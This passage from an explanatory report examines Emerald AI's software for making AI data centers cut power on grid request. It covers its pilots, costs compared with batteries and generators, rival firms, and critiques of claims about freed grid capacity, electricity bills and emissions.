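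EPRI and Rahkonen disagree about whether a data center could also cut its cooling on request. EPRI suggests chilling a building in advance or storing cold for later, which could keep the computers safe for tens of minutes or more with less cooling. Rahkonen sees very little to gain. In hot weather, the cooling system already runs near its limit, and reducing it can make computers slow down or shut down within minutes. In cold weather, outside air provides much of the cooling, so there is little cooling power to save.

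The published tests also did not use batteries or backup generators, or slow down work for paying customers. EPRI planned to begin testing in late 2026 at Aurora, which will be more than 700 times the size of the London cluster.

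## Who uses the software commercially, and what competes with it?

Emerald AI has named two commercial sites for its software, and Nvidia is the main user of both. One is Aurora, the 96-megawatt data center in Virginia, which did not appear to have opened by early December 2026. The other is a smaller data center in Santa Clara, California, where the city's utility is testing Conductor. Data center owners can also meet a utility's demands with batteries or generators, or by paying other customers to use less power.

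### Aurora

Emerald AI (2025) announced Aurora on October 29, 2025, together with Nvidia, EPRI, the grid operator PJM and Digital Realty, one of the world's biggest data center developers. Digital Realty was already building the site in Manassas and planned to open it in the first half of 2026. By March 2026, Blum reported that it would open "later this year", and by June the partners were aiming for late 2026, according to Construction Dive. Sivaram wrote on September 16 that the site was not yet operating, and there seem to be no reports of it opening since then.

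A delay of several months is normal for a building of this size and is weak evidence about the software. But it means Emerald AI still has no results from a full-size site more than a year after the announcement.

Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) called the Aurora data center the software's first commercial rollout. Nvidia will do real work there, but it is also an investor, so it isn't an ordinary customer. EPRI plans to run tests there with simulated emergencies, such as a summer heat wave or a sudden drop in renewable generation. The goal is to reduce power use while keeping service "acceptable" for important jobs, though the announcement doesn't define "acceptable".

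A 25 percent cut at Aurora would free 24 megawatts, enough for about 6,000 homes, compared with about six homes in the Phoenix test. To cut that much power at the main meter, Conductor has to manage the cooling and on-site equipment that the earlier tests left out.

Arushi Sharma Frank, a senior adviser to Emerald AI, described the planned controls in an article for Latitude Media (2025). Information about the grid goes first to Emerald AI's platform, which consists of Conductor and its companion product, GridLink. The platform sends instructions to the building's management systems, which relay them to the computers. Batteries near the racks absorb spikes that last less than a second, and larger batteries smooth changes over seconds or minutes. If this works, Aurora would also handle the very fast power swings that Conductor can't handle alone.

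Digital Realty is building Aurora to a new certification standard for flexible data centers. According to Axios, Nvidia leads the work on the standard with Emerald AI, EPRI and PJM. Nvidia and Emerald AI are therefore helping to write the rules for products they sell, although PJM also has input. Sivaram told S&P Global that he wanted PJM involved to make sure the demonstration meets the grid's needs.

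The announcement doesn't say that Aurora got its grid connection sooner by agreeing to adjust its power use. Even perfect test results would therefore not show whether utilities will connect a building earlier because of the software. The Santa Clara project comes closer to showing that.

### Santa Clara

Santa Clara's city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, serves 58 data centers in an area of 19.3 square miles. In *Keeping Data Centers Clean and in the Public Interest*, the utility's director, Procos (2026), reports a peak demand of 746 megawatts and a load of about 37 megawatts per square mile, nearly six times that of neighboring Palo Alto.

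The utility has run short of capacity. Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data center in Santa Clara, and about six years later the building was still an empty shell waiting for full power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers in Nvidia’s Hometown Stand Empty Awaiting Power* (2025). Stack Infrastructure's 48-megawatt project nearby was also vacant. Stack had sought planning approval in 2021, and under its agreement with the utility, new power is expected to arrive through 2027, Fortune (2025) reported. The City of Santa Clara (2026) describes a $459 million expansion that should double the utility's capacity.

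Silicon Valley Power (2026) announced its pilot with Emerald AI on April 21. The first site is a "multi-megawatt" data center where Nvidia runs AI jobs. The utility doesn't give the exact size, but even two megawatts would be about 15 times the London cluster. In the first phase, the utility's operators will watch the site's load in real time, send requests to reduce it during simulated emergencies and check whether it falls. The emergencies in London were also simulated.

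In The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*, Procos said that if a transmission line fails today, his operators can disconnect a feeder, a circuit that may supply three or four data centers. They might have to drop 200 megawatts when they need to drop only 50, and often someone has to drive to the substation to do it. He would prefer to send data centers a message asking them to cut, say, 100 megawatts.

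A rough calculation suggests that this is possible but demanding. Data centers use about 55 percent of the utility's power, according to his presentation. If their share is the same at peak demand, they draw about 410 megawatts, and a 25 percent cut would free about 103 megawatts. But that would require every data center in the city to take part, including those that run websites and business software instead of AI training.

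### Who may order a cut

Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, told Construction Dive that utilities keep full authority to order cuts in power use. The utility and the data center agree in advance on the maximum size and length of a cut, the minimum notice and how often the utility can ask for one. The data center also sets "hard floors" for its power, which protect critical jobs "under all circumstances".

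Silicon Valley Power's chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, said that a data center that wants a faster connection and extra capacity must give the utility complete control of the breaker that connects it, a condition he called "non-negotiable". This conflicts with Shah's promise, because a utility that can open the breaker can cut power below any floor that the software respects.

Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI said data center operators find the idea hard to accept because they lose control, and because a sudden loss of power could damage hardware that is probably worth more than many of the grid's own assets. She added that disconnecting a gigawatt-scale data center all at once would create new problems for the grid.

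For a planner, though, the breaker largely makes up for the small number of tests. A utility that can disconnect a site itself doesn't need proof that Conductor works 99.9 percent of the time, because if the software fails, the data center loses power and its neighbors don't. This also gives the data center a strong reason to buy good software, since a controlled 25 percent reduction is far better than losing all its power.

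Sivaram says any data center can opt in to the program and receive more capacity if it is willing to be flexible. The utility says the pilot will inform plans for "phased energization", in which a growing data center gets its power in stages. Neither Sivaram nor the utility appears to have published the size of the cuts, the number of hours a year or a price. Procos sees the software as a way to "bridge the gap" until the new lines are ready, much like the provisional service that federal researchers have described. He doesn't expect it to change his long-term construction plans.

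Pacific Gas and Electric, a neighboring utility that serves most of northern California, already has a similar program called Flex Connect for larger customers on its local distribution network. These customers can get power in months instead of waiting several years for a firm connection, according to Martucci (2026), in *PG&E sees rising interest in ‘customer-driven’ flexible interconnection pilot*.

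### The power producers and DSX Flex

In March 2026, Nvidia and Emerald AI announced a partnership with six energy companies: AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra. The companies will evaluate power plants that could supply flexible data centers, according to Adhimi in *NVIDIA and Emerald AI partner on grid-flexible AI factories*. This does not commit them to building anything or buying Conductor.

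Under the plan, a data center would open with its own generators and batteries, which the industry calls bridge power, while it waits for a grid connection. Once connected, it would draw from the grid most of the time and use its on-site power during peaks. It could also send surplus power back to the grid. Sivaram presents this as an alternative to data centers that stay permanently off the grid. Spieler likewise told Blum that Nvidia wants "to have as much connected to the grid as possible".

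This arrangement suits the power producers, who would have plants to build and electricity to sell, but it may leave less for Emerald AI's original product to do. If the 200-megawatt data center from the first section had 100 megawatts of its own generation, it could keep its promise to the utility without slowing any jobs. Conductor would then mainly control when the generators start. Chen reports in *Nvidia and Emerald AI partner with utilities* that the companies believe sites without their own power plants could also get larger and faster connections.

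The technical side of the partnership is DSX Flex, Nvidia's link between grid signals and chips. It is part of DSX, Nvidia's published reference design for a data center built around its Vera Rubin chips. Conductor works one level above DSX Flex. It decides how much of a cut in grid power should come from jobs, batteries and generators, and DSX Flex gives it a standard way to reach the equipment. Nvidia introduced DSX in October 2025 and said it would validate the design at its research center in Manassas.

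This could help Emerald AI a great deal, because developers who follow Nvidia's design would have the necessary connections in place before they spoke to Emerald AI. In Phoenix, the team had to install its own program on every server. But Nvidia controls the design, and it could let rivals use DSX Flex on the same terms or write its own version of Conductor. For now, Spieler says that Nvidia sells through partners, both huge companies and AI startups.

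### What it costs to stop a megawatt of chips

Slowing computers requires no new equipment, but it leaves expensive chips idle. Spieler estimates that each megawatt of data center takes about $20 million of investment. To recover that in five years, an owner must earn $4 million a year from each megawatt. An assumed profit of $1 million a year brings the total to $5 million, or about $570 an hour. The owner forgoes roughly that amount for every hour that one megawatt of chips is stopped. The figure excludes the cost of electricity, most of which is saved when the chips stop.

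The true figure could be lower if the software uses mild power caps instead of stopping chips, or if a cluster that isn't always busy catches up later at no cost. It could also be much higher if a customer misses a deadline and switches providers.

For comparison, a battery that can supply a megawatt for four hours would cost $1 million, or about $67,000 a year before interest, assuming an installed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour and a 15-year life. If the site already owns a diesel generator for backup, the main expense is fuel. The generator burns around 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, which costs about $280 at an assumed $4 a gallon.

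The table shows the yearly cost of reducing demand by one megawatt. The hours in the last three rows come from EPRI's flexibility classes.

| Hours of cuts per year | Stopping chips | Four-hour battery | Fuel for an existing generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $29,000 | $67,000 | $14,000 |
| 88 (Class A) | $50,000 | $67,000 | $25,000 |
| 438 (Class B maximum) | $250,000 | $67,000 | $123,000 |
| 701 (Class D maximum) | $400,000 | $67,000 | $196,000 |

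On these assumptions, stopping chips for up to about 117 hours a year costs less than a battery. If batteries cost half as much, the limit falls to about 58 hours. Emerald AI's original method therefore best suits the rare peaks for which Sivaram promotes it. A utility that wants relief almost every day would do better with batteries, as long as each cut is short enough. A four-hour battery is little help in a cut that lasts longer than a day, which leaves running a generator or stopping work.

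The existing generator is cheaper than idle chips in every row. Owners might still slow the chips because of air-quality limits on diesel engines and because they are nervous about their backup equipment. Kelly Morgan, an analyst at S&P Global, said data centers have not been inclined to reduce their load or switch to backup power because both are "tricky and a little risky".

These cost differences hardly matter to the owner when cuts are rare. If cuts total 50 hours a year, stopping a megawatt of chips costs $15,000 more than running the generator, but the same megawatt earns $5 million. The owner will care more about which method the utility accepts, what the permits allow and how soon the equipment can arrive. Software has an advantage in timing over a new battery, which has to be ordered, installed and connected.

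Modeling by researchers at Boston University, where Emerald AI's chief scientist teaches, suggests that the power used by AI jobs can be cut by 18 to 55 percent of its average while still meeting customers' requirements, according to Construction Dive. A site that must commit to a larger cut needs batteries or generators in addition to the software.

### Why an earlier connection is worth more

Demand-response payments can cover the cost of rare cuts in power use, but they are small next to what AI chips earn. PJM's capacity auction for the year from June 2026 set a price of about $329 per megawatt per day, so a customer that could reliably cut its load by one megawatt would earn up to about $120,000 a year. This would pay for about 210 hours of idle chips, which is more hours than EPRI's Class A requires.

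Data center owners still have little incentive to cut back, because $120,000 is only 2.4 percent of what the megawatt earns, and very few unhappy customers could cancel out that gain. Isaac Barrow, who manages data center growth at Portland General Electric, told Construction Dive that traditional bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will reduce such lucrative work when the utility asks.

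Connecting to the grid earlier is worth far more than demand-response payments. The 200-megawatt data center could open now if it promised to drop to 100 megawatts for 50 hours a year. At the assumed profit of $1 million per megawatt, it would earn $200 million for each year of earlier operation. Idling half its chips for those 50 hours would cost about $3 million, and 100 megawatts of demand response would earn about $12 million a year at PJM's price.

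The calculation counts only the profit from opening early because a developer who is still waiting has usually not bought the chips yet. That profit is also the least certain number in the calculation, but even at a tenth of the estimate, opening a year sooner would be worth $20 million, well above the payments. The difference would be several times larger if the developer avoided a wait of several years.

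Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, doubts that data center operators want to slow their work, but says they would rather have 80 percent of a data center running than none. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750-megawatt AI data center, says that anyone who wants large amounts of grid power today can't have it every hour of the year, and that if one company refuses those terms, a competitor will take them. Muthiah and Parmar argue in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* (2026) that developers in strained markets increasingly have to either bring their own power or be flexible in their power use.

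This incentive depends on the utility offering the trade. Where utilities still study every new customer at its full peak draw, a flexible data center waits as long as any other and gets only the small payments. The incentive also weakens once a site is connected, when the operator could start to treat its promise to the utility as a nuisance. That is a good reason for Silicon Valley Power to insist on controlling the breaker.

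### How Emerald AI could make money

Emerald AI has not published its prices, revenue or full customer list. It hasn't said whether Nvidia and Silicon Valley Power pay for the software or receive it as part of the pilot. An Nvidia case study describes large-scale commercial deployment as the next step, so revenue is probably small compared with the $150 million investors put in last August.

Emerald AI could charge both data centers and utilities. Data centers use Conductor to carry out cuts in power use, and utilities use the company's software to request the cuts, check that they happened and keep a record. Data centers have more to gain, so they are more likely to provide most of the revenue, but the product's value to them depends on the utilities' approval.

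If Emerald AI charged $10,000 per megawatt a year, the 200-megawatt data center would pay $2 million a year, or 1 percent of the profit from opening a year early. Few developers would object to that price. But Aurora would bring in less than $1 million a year. To reach $100 million in annual revenue, the company would need 10 gigawatts of customers, or more than 100 sites of Aurora's size. Its $1.05 billion valuation therefore depends on either a much higher price or very wide adoption.

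The revenue may also be temporary at some sites. If a utility sees flexibility as a temporary measure, as Procos does, the data center's obligation to be flexible could end when the new lines are finished. The owner might then keep Conductor to earn demand-response payments, but it would pay much less for that than for getting connected. Permanent flexible connections would suit Emerald AI better, but developers generally prefer a clear path to firm service.

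Large customers may not need the product. Google has its own software and about a gigawatt of demand response, and other big cloud companies have the engineers to do the same. Emerald AI's natural customers are smaller cloud companies, such as Nebius, and developers who rent out buildings and want help dealing with the utility.

### The rivals

Verrus, a data center company, takes the approach least like Emerald AI's. It builds flexibility into the site's batteries and electrical equipment instead of adjusting the computing. According to *Power Access for AI*, an article for the Washington think tank CSIS, Verrus worked with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory to demonstrate fast load cuts and a smooth separation from the grid on a 70-megawatt data center testbed. Frank, the Emerald AI adviser, wrote the article and has no obvious reason to favor a competitor.

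According to *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data center services, Verrus says it can respond within 10 seconds, remove its whole load from the grid within a minute and run on batteries for about four hours. That would provide the complete shutdown some planners requested after the Phoenix test, which Conductor can't provide by slowing jobs. It would also work for live inference. Verrus planned to open its first data centers in 2026 or 2027, so like Emerald AI it still has to prove itself commercially. Its method is also harder to add to a building someone else has already designed.

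GridCARE and Hammerhead AI are closer to Emerald AI because they mainly sell software. GridCARE looks for spare capacity on existing grids, which could help a developer find where a flexible data center would fit. Hammerhead AI tries to get more computing out of the power a data center already has. Both could be partners as easily as competitors. Lagonsin (2026), in *Sijbrandij launches data centre power coalition for AI*, reported that in July 2026 they joined Emerald AI, Voltus and eight other companies in a coalition of suppliers for AI data centers. The foundation behind the coalition wants developers to combine on-site power, flexible demand and faster connections instead of negotiating for each separately.

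Voltus offers the most direct way to avoid slowing any computers. It assembles virtual power plants, groups of other customers' batteries and adjustable equipment that it manages as one resource. Google had planned to pay Voltus for 100 megawatts of this capacity in PJM's territory and has since raised the amount, according to Canary Media's *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*. Voltus' chief executive, Dana Guernsey, compared such "bring your own new capacity" contracts to the long-term purchase agreements that helped finance large solar and wind farms, in an interview described in *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race* (Trabish, 2026).

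This is awkward for Emerald AI, because Google is its partner in the alliance and could be its best advertisement. By the estimate above, a data center should be willing to pay up to $570 an hour to keep a megawatt of chips running. A supermarket that turns down its freezers or a household that supplies power from its battery will probably accept less. When a whole region is short of power, paying them makes sense and relieves the grid as much as cutting the data center's own use would.

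Location limits this approach. If the bottleneck is the line or substation that serves the data center, using less power at a freezer 50 miles away doesn't help. The reduction has to come from customers behind the same bottleneck, and a new data center may be much larger than all of its neighbors combined. Silicon Valley Power has this problem, with 58 data centers on a small network. The alternatives to slowing chips there are on-site batteries and generators, or batteries that the utility buys. Procos lists a 50-megawatt, four-hour battery project in the city among the utility's plans.

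## Would flexible data centers free 100 gigawatts and lower electricity bills?

Sivaram argues that if data centers cut their power use during the grid's worst hours, the existing American grid would have room for 100 gigawatts of them, and everyone's electricity rates would fall. The 100-gigawatt claim comes from a Duke University study that compared demand with past peaks but didn't check whether power lines could carry the new load. The claim about rates comes from a model of one imaginary utility, in which data centers provide only part of the flexibility. Both effects are probably real, but his figures overstate their size and certainty.

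### Where the 100 gigawatts comes from

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues asked how much new demand American grids could serve if the new customers cut their use whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its previous peak. Tyler Norris, the lead author, now works at Google.

The team used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which match supply and demand in their regions and together serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. For each region, it set the limits at the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years, reasoning that planners had already prepared for that much. It then added the same amount of new load to every hour and counted any energy above the limits as curtailment.

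Suppose a region's record demand is 100 gigawatts and new data centers need 10. When existing customers use 85 gigawatts, the data centers can run at full power. At 94, they have to cut 4 gigawatts, or 40 percent of their load. At 100, they have to shut down.

The team increased the new load until curtailment reached a chosen share of the energy the new customers would use in a year at full power:

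| Energy given up | Room for new load | Hours per year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 100-gigawatt figure is rounded up from the second row. PJM's region has the most room at that level, with 18 gigawatts, and Texas has 10. Regions where demand is steady through the busiest season, such as California, have less room for their size than regions with sharp peaks, such as Arizona.

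These energy losses are small. In Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, Norris compared the loss at the lowest level to 90 percent of one day a year. By the same arithmetic, a data center would lose just under two days' worth of energy a year at the 98-gigawatt level.

The 100 gigawatts is room for new demand, so it wouldn't give existing customers any extra power. Greenbaum (2026) wrongly writes in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* that flexible data centers could "free up" 100 gigawatts, and also credits the calculation to Sivaram.

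### How deep the cuts have to be

In the Phoenix paper, Colangelo and colleagues write that data centers could unlock up to 100 gigawatts by cutting their power use by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. They describe this as "far less than 1%" of the time, but 200 hours is 2.3 percent of a year. They probably confused time with energy, since a 25 percent cut over those hours would reduce annual energy use by about 0.6 percent. Song and colleagues mistakenly describe the study's 0.25 percent as a share of annual peak demand.

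A more serious problem is that the 25 percent is an average. Giving up 0.5 percent of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 44 hours. Spread over 177 hours, that is an average cut of about 25 percent. But Norris and colleagues found that a cut of 25 percent or less is enough in only 106 of those hours. The other 71 hours need deeper cuts, including 22 that need a cut of more than half. If demand from a region's existing customers matches its record, the new load has to fall to zero, as in the example.

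Data centers that can cut their power use by only 25 percent, as the Phoenix cluster did, therefore couldn't deliver the 98 gigawatts by this method. In each region's record hour, they would still draw three-quarters of their power, or more than 73 gigawatts across all regions. The grid's worst hours need the deepest cuts, although Sivaram writes that data centers need to be "just moderately flexible" in those hours.

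Norris and colleagues count on-site generators and moving jobs to other regions, not only software, as ways to reduce a data center's draw from the grid. With enough batteries or generators, a data center could make even the deepest cuts, but much of the 100 gigawatts would then depend on equipment that somebody has to buy.

### Power lines and other limits

A region can have plenty of spare power plants while the substation next to a proposed data center is full. Norris and colleagues didn't model the network, and they warn that their results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of how much load the system can add. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026), a later paper on connecting AI data centers, describes the Duke estimate as using a coarse model of flexibility and ignoring how power flows through the network.

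The study also leaves out how quickly power plants can change their output. In grids with a lot of solar power, shortages increasingly occur outside peak demand, such as after sunset, so keeping demand below its previous record doesn't guarantee enough supply.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low. For example, the study doesn't count the generating capacity that utilities keep beyond what their record demand requires. But that reserve covers plant failures and extreme weather, so planners can't simply give it to data centers.

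Data centers will also compete for this spare capacity with factories, electric cars and heat pumps, most of which will be harder to turn down. Norris and colleagues cite a federal forecast that peak demand could grow by 128 gigawatts by 2029, and estimates that data centers will add as much as 65 gigawatts over that period.

A newer study does include the network. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes how the Harvard engineer Le Xie and colleagues placed data centers of 1 or 2 gigawatts on a simulated grid about the size of Texas's. The number of sites that could take such a load rose by 9 to 21 percent when the data centers agreed to cut or shift their use during grid stress.

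That is useful, but much less dramatic than 100 gigawatts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Xie's team counted sites for very large campuses and the Duke team counted gigawatts. Still, Xie's result suggests that local power lines couldn't support such campuses in many places where regional power plants have spare capacity. The Duke team's 98 gigawatts is a reasonable first estimate of the spare capacity in the country's power plants, but nobody has shown that power lines could deliver it.

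### What the bill estimate assumes

New data centers can raise or lower other customers' bills. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found data centers raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent between 2021 and 2025. But data centers also help pay for existing plants and lines, which cost about the same regardless of how much electricity customers use.

*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a report by the consulting firm Brattle, illustrates this with a utility whose new customers pay it $450 million a year. If serving them costs $500 million, everyone's rates rise by 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the shortfall. If flexibility reduces the cost to $380 million, including $30 million for the flexibility, rates fall by 0.4 cents.

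Their main estimate uses a more detailed model of an imaginary utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts. It adds 1,000 megawatts of new demand, half from large customers such as data centers and half from smaller ones such as electric cars and heat pumps:

| Scenario | Use of generating capacity | Average rate per kilowatt-hour | Utility's yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new demand | 43% | 14.0 cents | $317 million |
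| New demand, new plants and lines | 44% | 14.2 cents | $435 million |
| New demand, better use of the grid | 53% | 13.5 cents | $390 million |

Sivaram's statement that "each 10 percent gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent" comes from the last row. The gain is actually ten percentage points, from 43 to 53 percent, which means using the grid almost a quarter more. "Each" is also unjustified, because the model covers only one such increase, and Hledik and colleagues warn that further increases may bring smaller benefits or even extra costs. For example, equipment needs time to cool, and operators need periods of low demand for maintenance.

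Flexible data centers also provide only part of the 3.4 percent improvement. The model assumes that 250 of the 500 megawatts of large new loads need no new infrastructure, because those customers are flexible at peak times or have their own generators. It also adds 500 megawatts of batteries, controlled car charging, efficiency measures and similar resources, which replace 450 megawatts of power plants. Data centers and other large customers account for a little over a third of the generating capacity these measures avoid.

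The report's sponsors have an interest in its subject. According to the Brattle Group, the nonprofit GridLab and the Utilize Coalition commissioned it, and the coalition's members include Google, Tesla and Verrus, a flexible data center company.

### Who would get the savings

The model applies the same 3.4 percent reduction to all customers, including the data centers. A household that pays $150 a month would save about $5 a month. American rates rose by an average of 5.6 percent a year over the last five years, according to Hledik and colleagues, so the one-time reduction would cancel about seven months of increases. Many households' bills would probably still rise, but more slowly.

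The utility in the model would earn $45 million a year less by using its grid better than by building more, even though its shareholders would keep some of the savings. Utilities traditionally earn a return on what they build, which gives them a financial reason to prefer new lines and plants to flexible customers unless regulators change that incentive.

Hledik and colleagues extend their result to the whole country and estimate savings of $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years. Their model uses a vertically integrated utility, which owns both power plants and lines, and Utility Dive describes the savings as going to customers of such utilities. Many utilities in PJM's region own only the local wires, and their customers depend on market prices for power. Hledik and colleagues write that capacity prices there may stay high if demand grows much faster than supply.

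Regulators could also protect households by making data centers pay the full cost of serving them. In the model, regulators don't do this, which is why rates rise in its second scenario. If data centers already paid the full cost, more of the savings from flexibility would go to them and less to other customers.

Two other modeling studies also estimate savings of a few percent. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) summarizes a second Duke study, in which flexible data centers lower retail prices by about 0.5 to 2.8 percent and save the electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade in most scenarios. *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026) estimates that flexibility could lower total system costs by up to 5 percent in Texas, 4 percent in the Mid-Atlantic and 2 percent in the West.

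The MIT study measures savings against a future in which the same data centers run inflexibly. Adding those data centers raises total costs by up to 30 percent in Texas, and flexibility offsets only a fraction of that increase. Bills don't necessarily rise by the same percentage, because the cost is spread over more electricity.

Greenbaum also suggests that easier connections could attract so many new data centers that the savings disappear. This concern is reasonable because the first flexible data centers can use spare capacity and help pay for it, but once it is gone, the next ones will need new plants and lines. Households will then benefit only if the data centers pay for that construction.

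### Why emissions could rise

Senga and colleagues used a model that calculates the cheapest mix of power plants and when each one runs. They simulated 2030 in three regions and let data centers shift some of their work by up to 24 hours. Costs fell in all three regions, but the effect on carbon dioxide emissions depended on which plants were available.

In the model, wind and solar supplied about 54 percent of Texas's electricity. Data centers moved work into hours when this power was plentiful, which made it worthwhile to build more wind farms and close coal plants. With full flexibility, emissions fell by 38.5 percent. *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling* (Mazumder and Sang, 2026) found a similar pattern on a 2,000-node test grid, where flexible jobs moved to hours when electricity was cheap and renewable power was usually plentiful.

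Wind and solar supply only 22 percent of electricity in the Mid-Atlantic. Data centers there first moved work to sunny hours, but once they had used up the available solar power, the next cheapest electricity came from coal plants at night and in the early morning. Coal plants are expensive to turn up and down, so they run more cheaply when demand is steadier. Average use of the remaining coal plants rose from 50 to 59 percent, even though some coal plants closed sooner.

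Full flexibility raised emissions in the Mid-Atlantic by 4.2 percent, or about 12 million metric tons a year, according to the study's table of results, though its introduction gives a maximum increase of 3 percent. With a carbon price of $10 a ton, flexibility lowered emissions by about 4 percent.

The second Duke study's long-run projections are more optimistic. It finds that emissions may rise at first, as existing fossil-fuel plants run more, but generally fall later because utilities build fewer gas plants. New gas capacity falls by 10 to 50 percent across its scenarios. The two studies' near-term projections are mostly similar, but they differ on how soon cleaner investment offsets the early rise in emissions.

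The MIT result applies mainly to data centers that move work every day to save money. Emerald AI's central proposal is to cut power for perhaps 50 to 200 hours a year, which moves less than 1 percent of a site's energy and can't have much direct effect on coal use. Opening data centers sooner has a larger effect. In the MIT model, data center growth adds 47 million tons of emissions a year in the Mid-Atlantic, about four times as much as flexibility does. If faster connections let some of that growth happen earlier, its emissions will also start earlier, unless the developers would otherwise have used their own gas generators.

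### What flexibility costs and where it comes from

The MIT model assumes that moving computing work costs nothing. Three Georgia Tech researchers, Ji, Crozier and Liska, tried to estimate that cost in *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (2026). They simulated a 400-GPU data center over five days, with 150 jobs that could wait in a queue, then raised the price of electricity for a short period to see how the operator would respond.

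Adjusting the cooling was worthwhile at about $30 per megawatt-hour. Moving small jobs that fill gaps in the schedule often became worthwhile at $30 to $300. Reordering or delaying other jobs first became worthwhile at $600, which is close to the earlier estimate of $570 an hour for stopping a megawatt of chips. Most of that flexibility appeared only above $3,000.

Prices above $3,000 are rare, so the simulation suggests that ordinary electricity prices will lead data centers to provide only a small part of the flexibility that is technically possible. But the scheduling model doesn't include power capping, which is often the cheapest control Emerald AI has. It also covers only jobs that can wait, so the simulated data center is more flexible than one that serves live requests.

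*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) compares training and inference. In its simulation, slowing the chips can reduce a training site's power to 52 percent of normal. Inference that tolerates some delay can fall only to 78 percent, and live inference can't slow down at all. A 300-megawatt training site provided 84 percent of the total response, partly because it was larger than the two inference sites.

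### What happens as inference grows

Inference may already account for more AI computing than training does. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that training accounts for 30 percent of a model's annual energy footprint and inference for 60 percent. *AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that inference makes up 80 to 90 percent of AI computing demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that inference's share should grow because it brings in revenue, whereas training is an expense.

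A rough calculation with the simulated limits above shows that data centers could cut a smaller share of their power use as inference makes up more of it. If half of all inference can tolerate some delay, and training and inference use equal amounts of power, data centers could cut about 29 percent by slowing their chips. They could cut 18 percent if inference makes up 80 percent of power use, and 15 percent if it makes up 90 percent. If no inference can be delayed, the last two figures fall to about 10 and 5 percent.

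Pausing training jobs would allow larger cuts, but there is less training to pause as inference makes up more of the workload. Many sites that rely only on slowing jobs would then be unable to reach the average cut of 25 percent on which the 100-gigawatt figure is based. Inference may also be busiest when demand on the grid is highest, because it depends on when people use it, whereas training draws fairly steady power.

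Researchers are looking for ways around this. *AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* simulates sending requests to data centers across PJM's region according to conditions on the grid. In the simulation, this served growing demand at a lower operating cost than routing by computing resources or electricity prices, without overloading existing lines. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) studies sending requests to different models, which use different amounts of power. During a power shortage, a company could send simple questions to smaller models, though some answers might get worse.

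Both are promising, but neither shows how much commercial inference can move. *From Barrier to Bridge* lists this as an open research problem. It is probably the most important unknown in the case for flexible computing, although using batteries would avoid the problem.

### Will data centers cooperate?

If the only reward is cheaper electricity, Georgia Tech's price estimates support the usual objection that nobody will slow down chips that cost so much. But a faster connection is worth far more, as the earlier calculations showed. *How data centers can better manage energy use* (Dizikes, 2026) quotes MIT economist Christopher Knittel as saying that tech firms "would take that deal" and would rather connect a year earlier than wait.

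Knittel adds that companies don't want to be the only ones with flexible data centers, because their competitors would keep running, but that they would accept flexibility if it were required of everyone. This is a reason to set one rule for all of them.

### What if many sites have to respond at once?

A heat wave could require cuts from every data center in a region on the same afternoon. Suppose 100 sites each promise to cut 25 megawatts, or 2,500 in total. If each fails one time in 20, independently of the others, about five would fail in a typical event. More than ten would fail only about 1 percent of the time, so a planner who counted on 2,250 megawatts would usually get at least that much.

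But the failures may not be independent. If all 100 sites use the same software, one faulty update or lost connection could stop the whole 2,500 megawatts of cuts. Sites that planned to send their work to one another would also have nowhere to send it. This risk matters more as more sites adopt Emerald AI's software. The published field tests provide no evidence about it because none involved more than two clusters.

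Norris and colleagues warn that large data centers could disturb local voltage where the grid is weak if they cut their power use quickly. If they respond slowly, the grid operator needs other reserves to cover the gap. Staggered cuts and gradual restarts would help, but someone has to coordinate them across competing companies.

Planners can also count on only part of the promised reduction. Hledik and colleagues assume that 100 megawatts of flexible resources replace only 90 megawatts of power plants, which they say is consistent with how PJM rates demand response. A failure that affects many sites at once needs a stronger backup. The Nicholas Institute (2026) proposes flexible connections in which customers back their promises with storage, on-site generation or changes to their operations. Silicon Valley Power's breaker gives the utility a similar backup, at the data center's expense.

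PJM may provide a large practical test. According to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, PJM's board has approved a framework that lets data centers bring new generation or accept early curtailment in return for a faster connection.

### Can data centers game the baseline?

When a utility pays a customer to use less power, it has to estimate how much the customer would otherwise have used. A data center that normally draws 80 megawatts could run extra jobs before an expected request to cut power, raise its draw to 100, and then drop to 75. The utility would measure a cut of 25 megawatts from the inflated baseline, although the real reduction was 5. The data center could also claim payment for a drop that would have happened anyway, such as the end of a training run.

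A flexible connection can avoid this problem by capping the site's power draw. If the contract limits the site to 75 megawatts during an event, the site's earlier consumption doesn't matter, and the utility can check compliance at the main meter.

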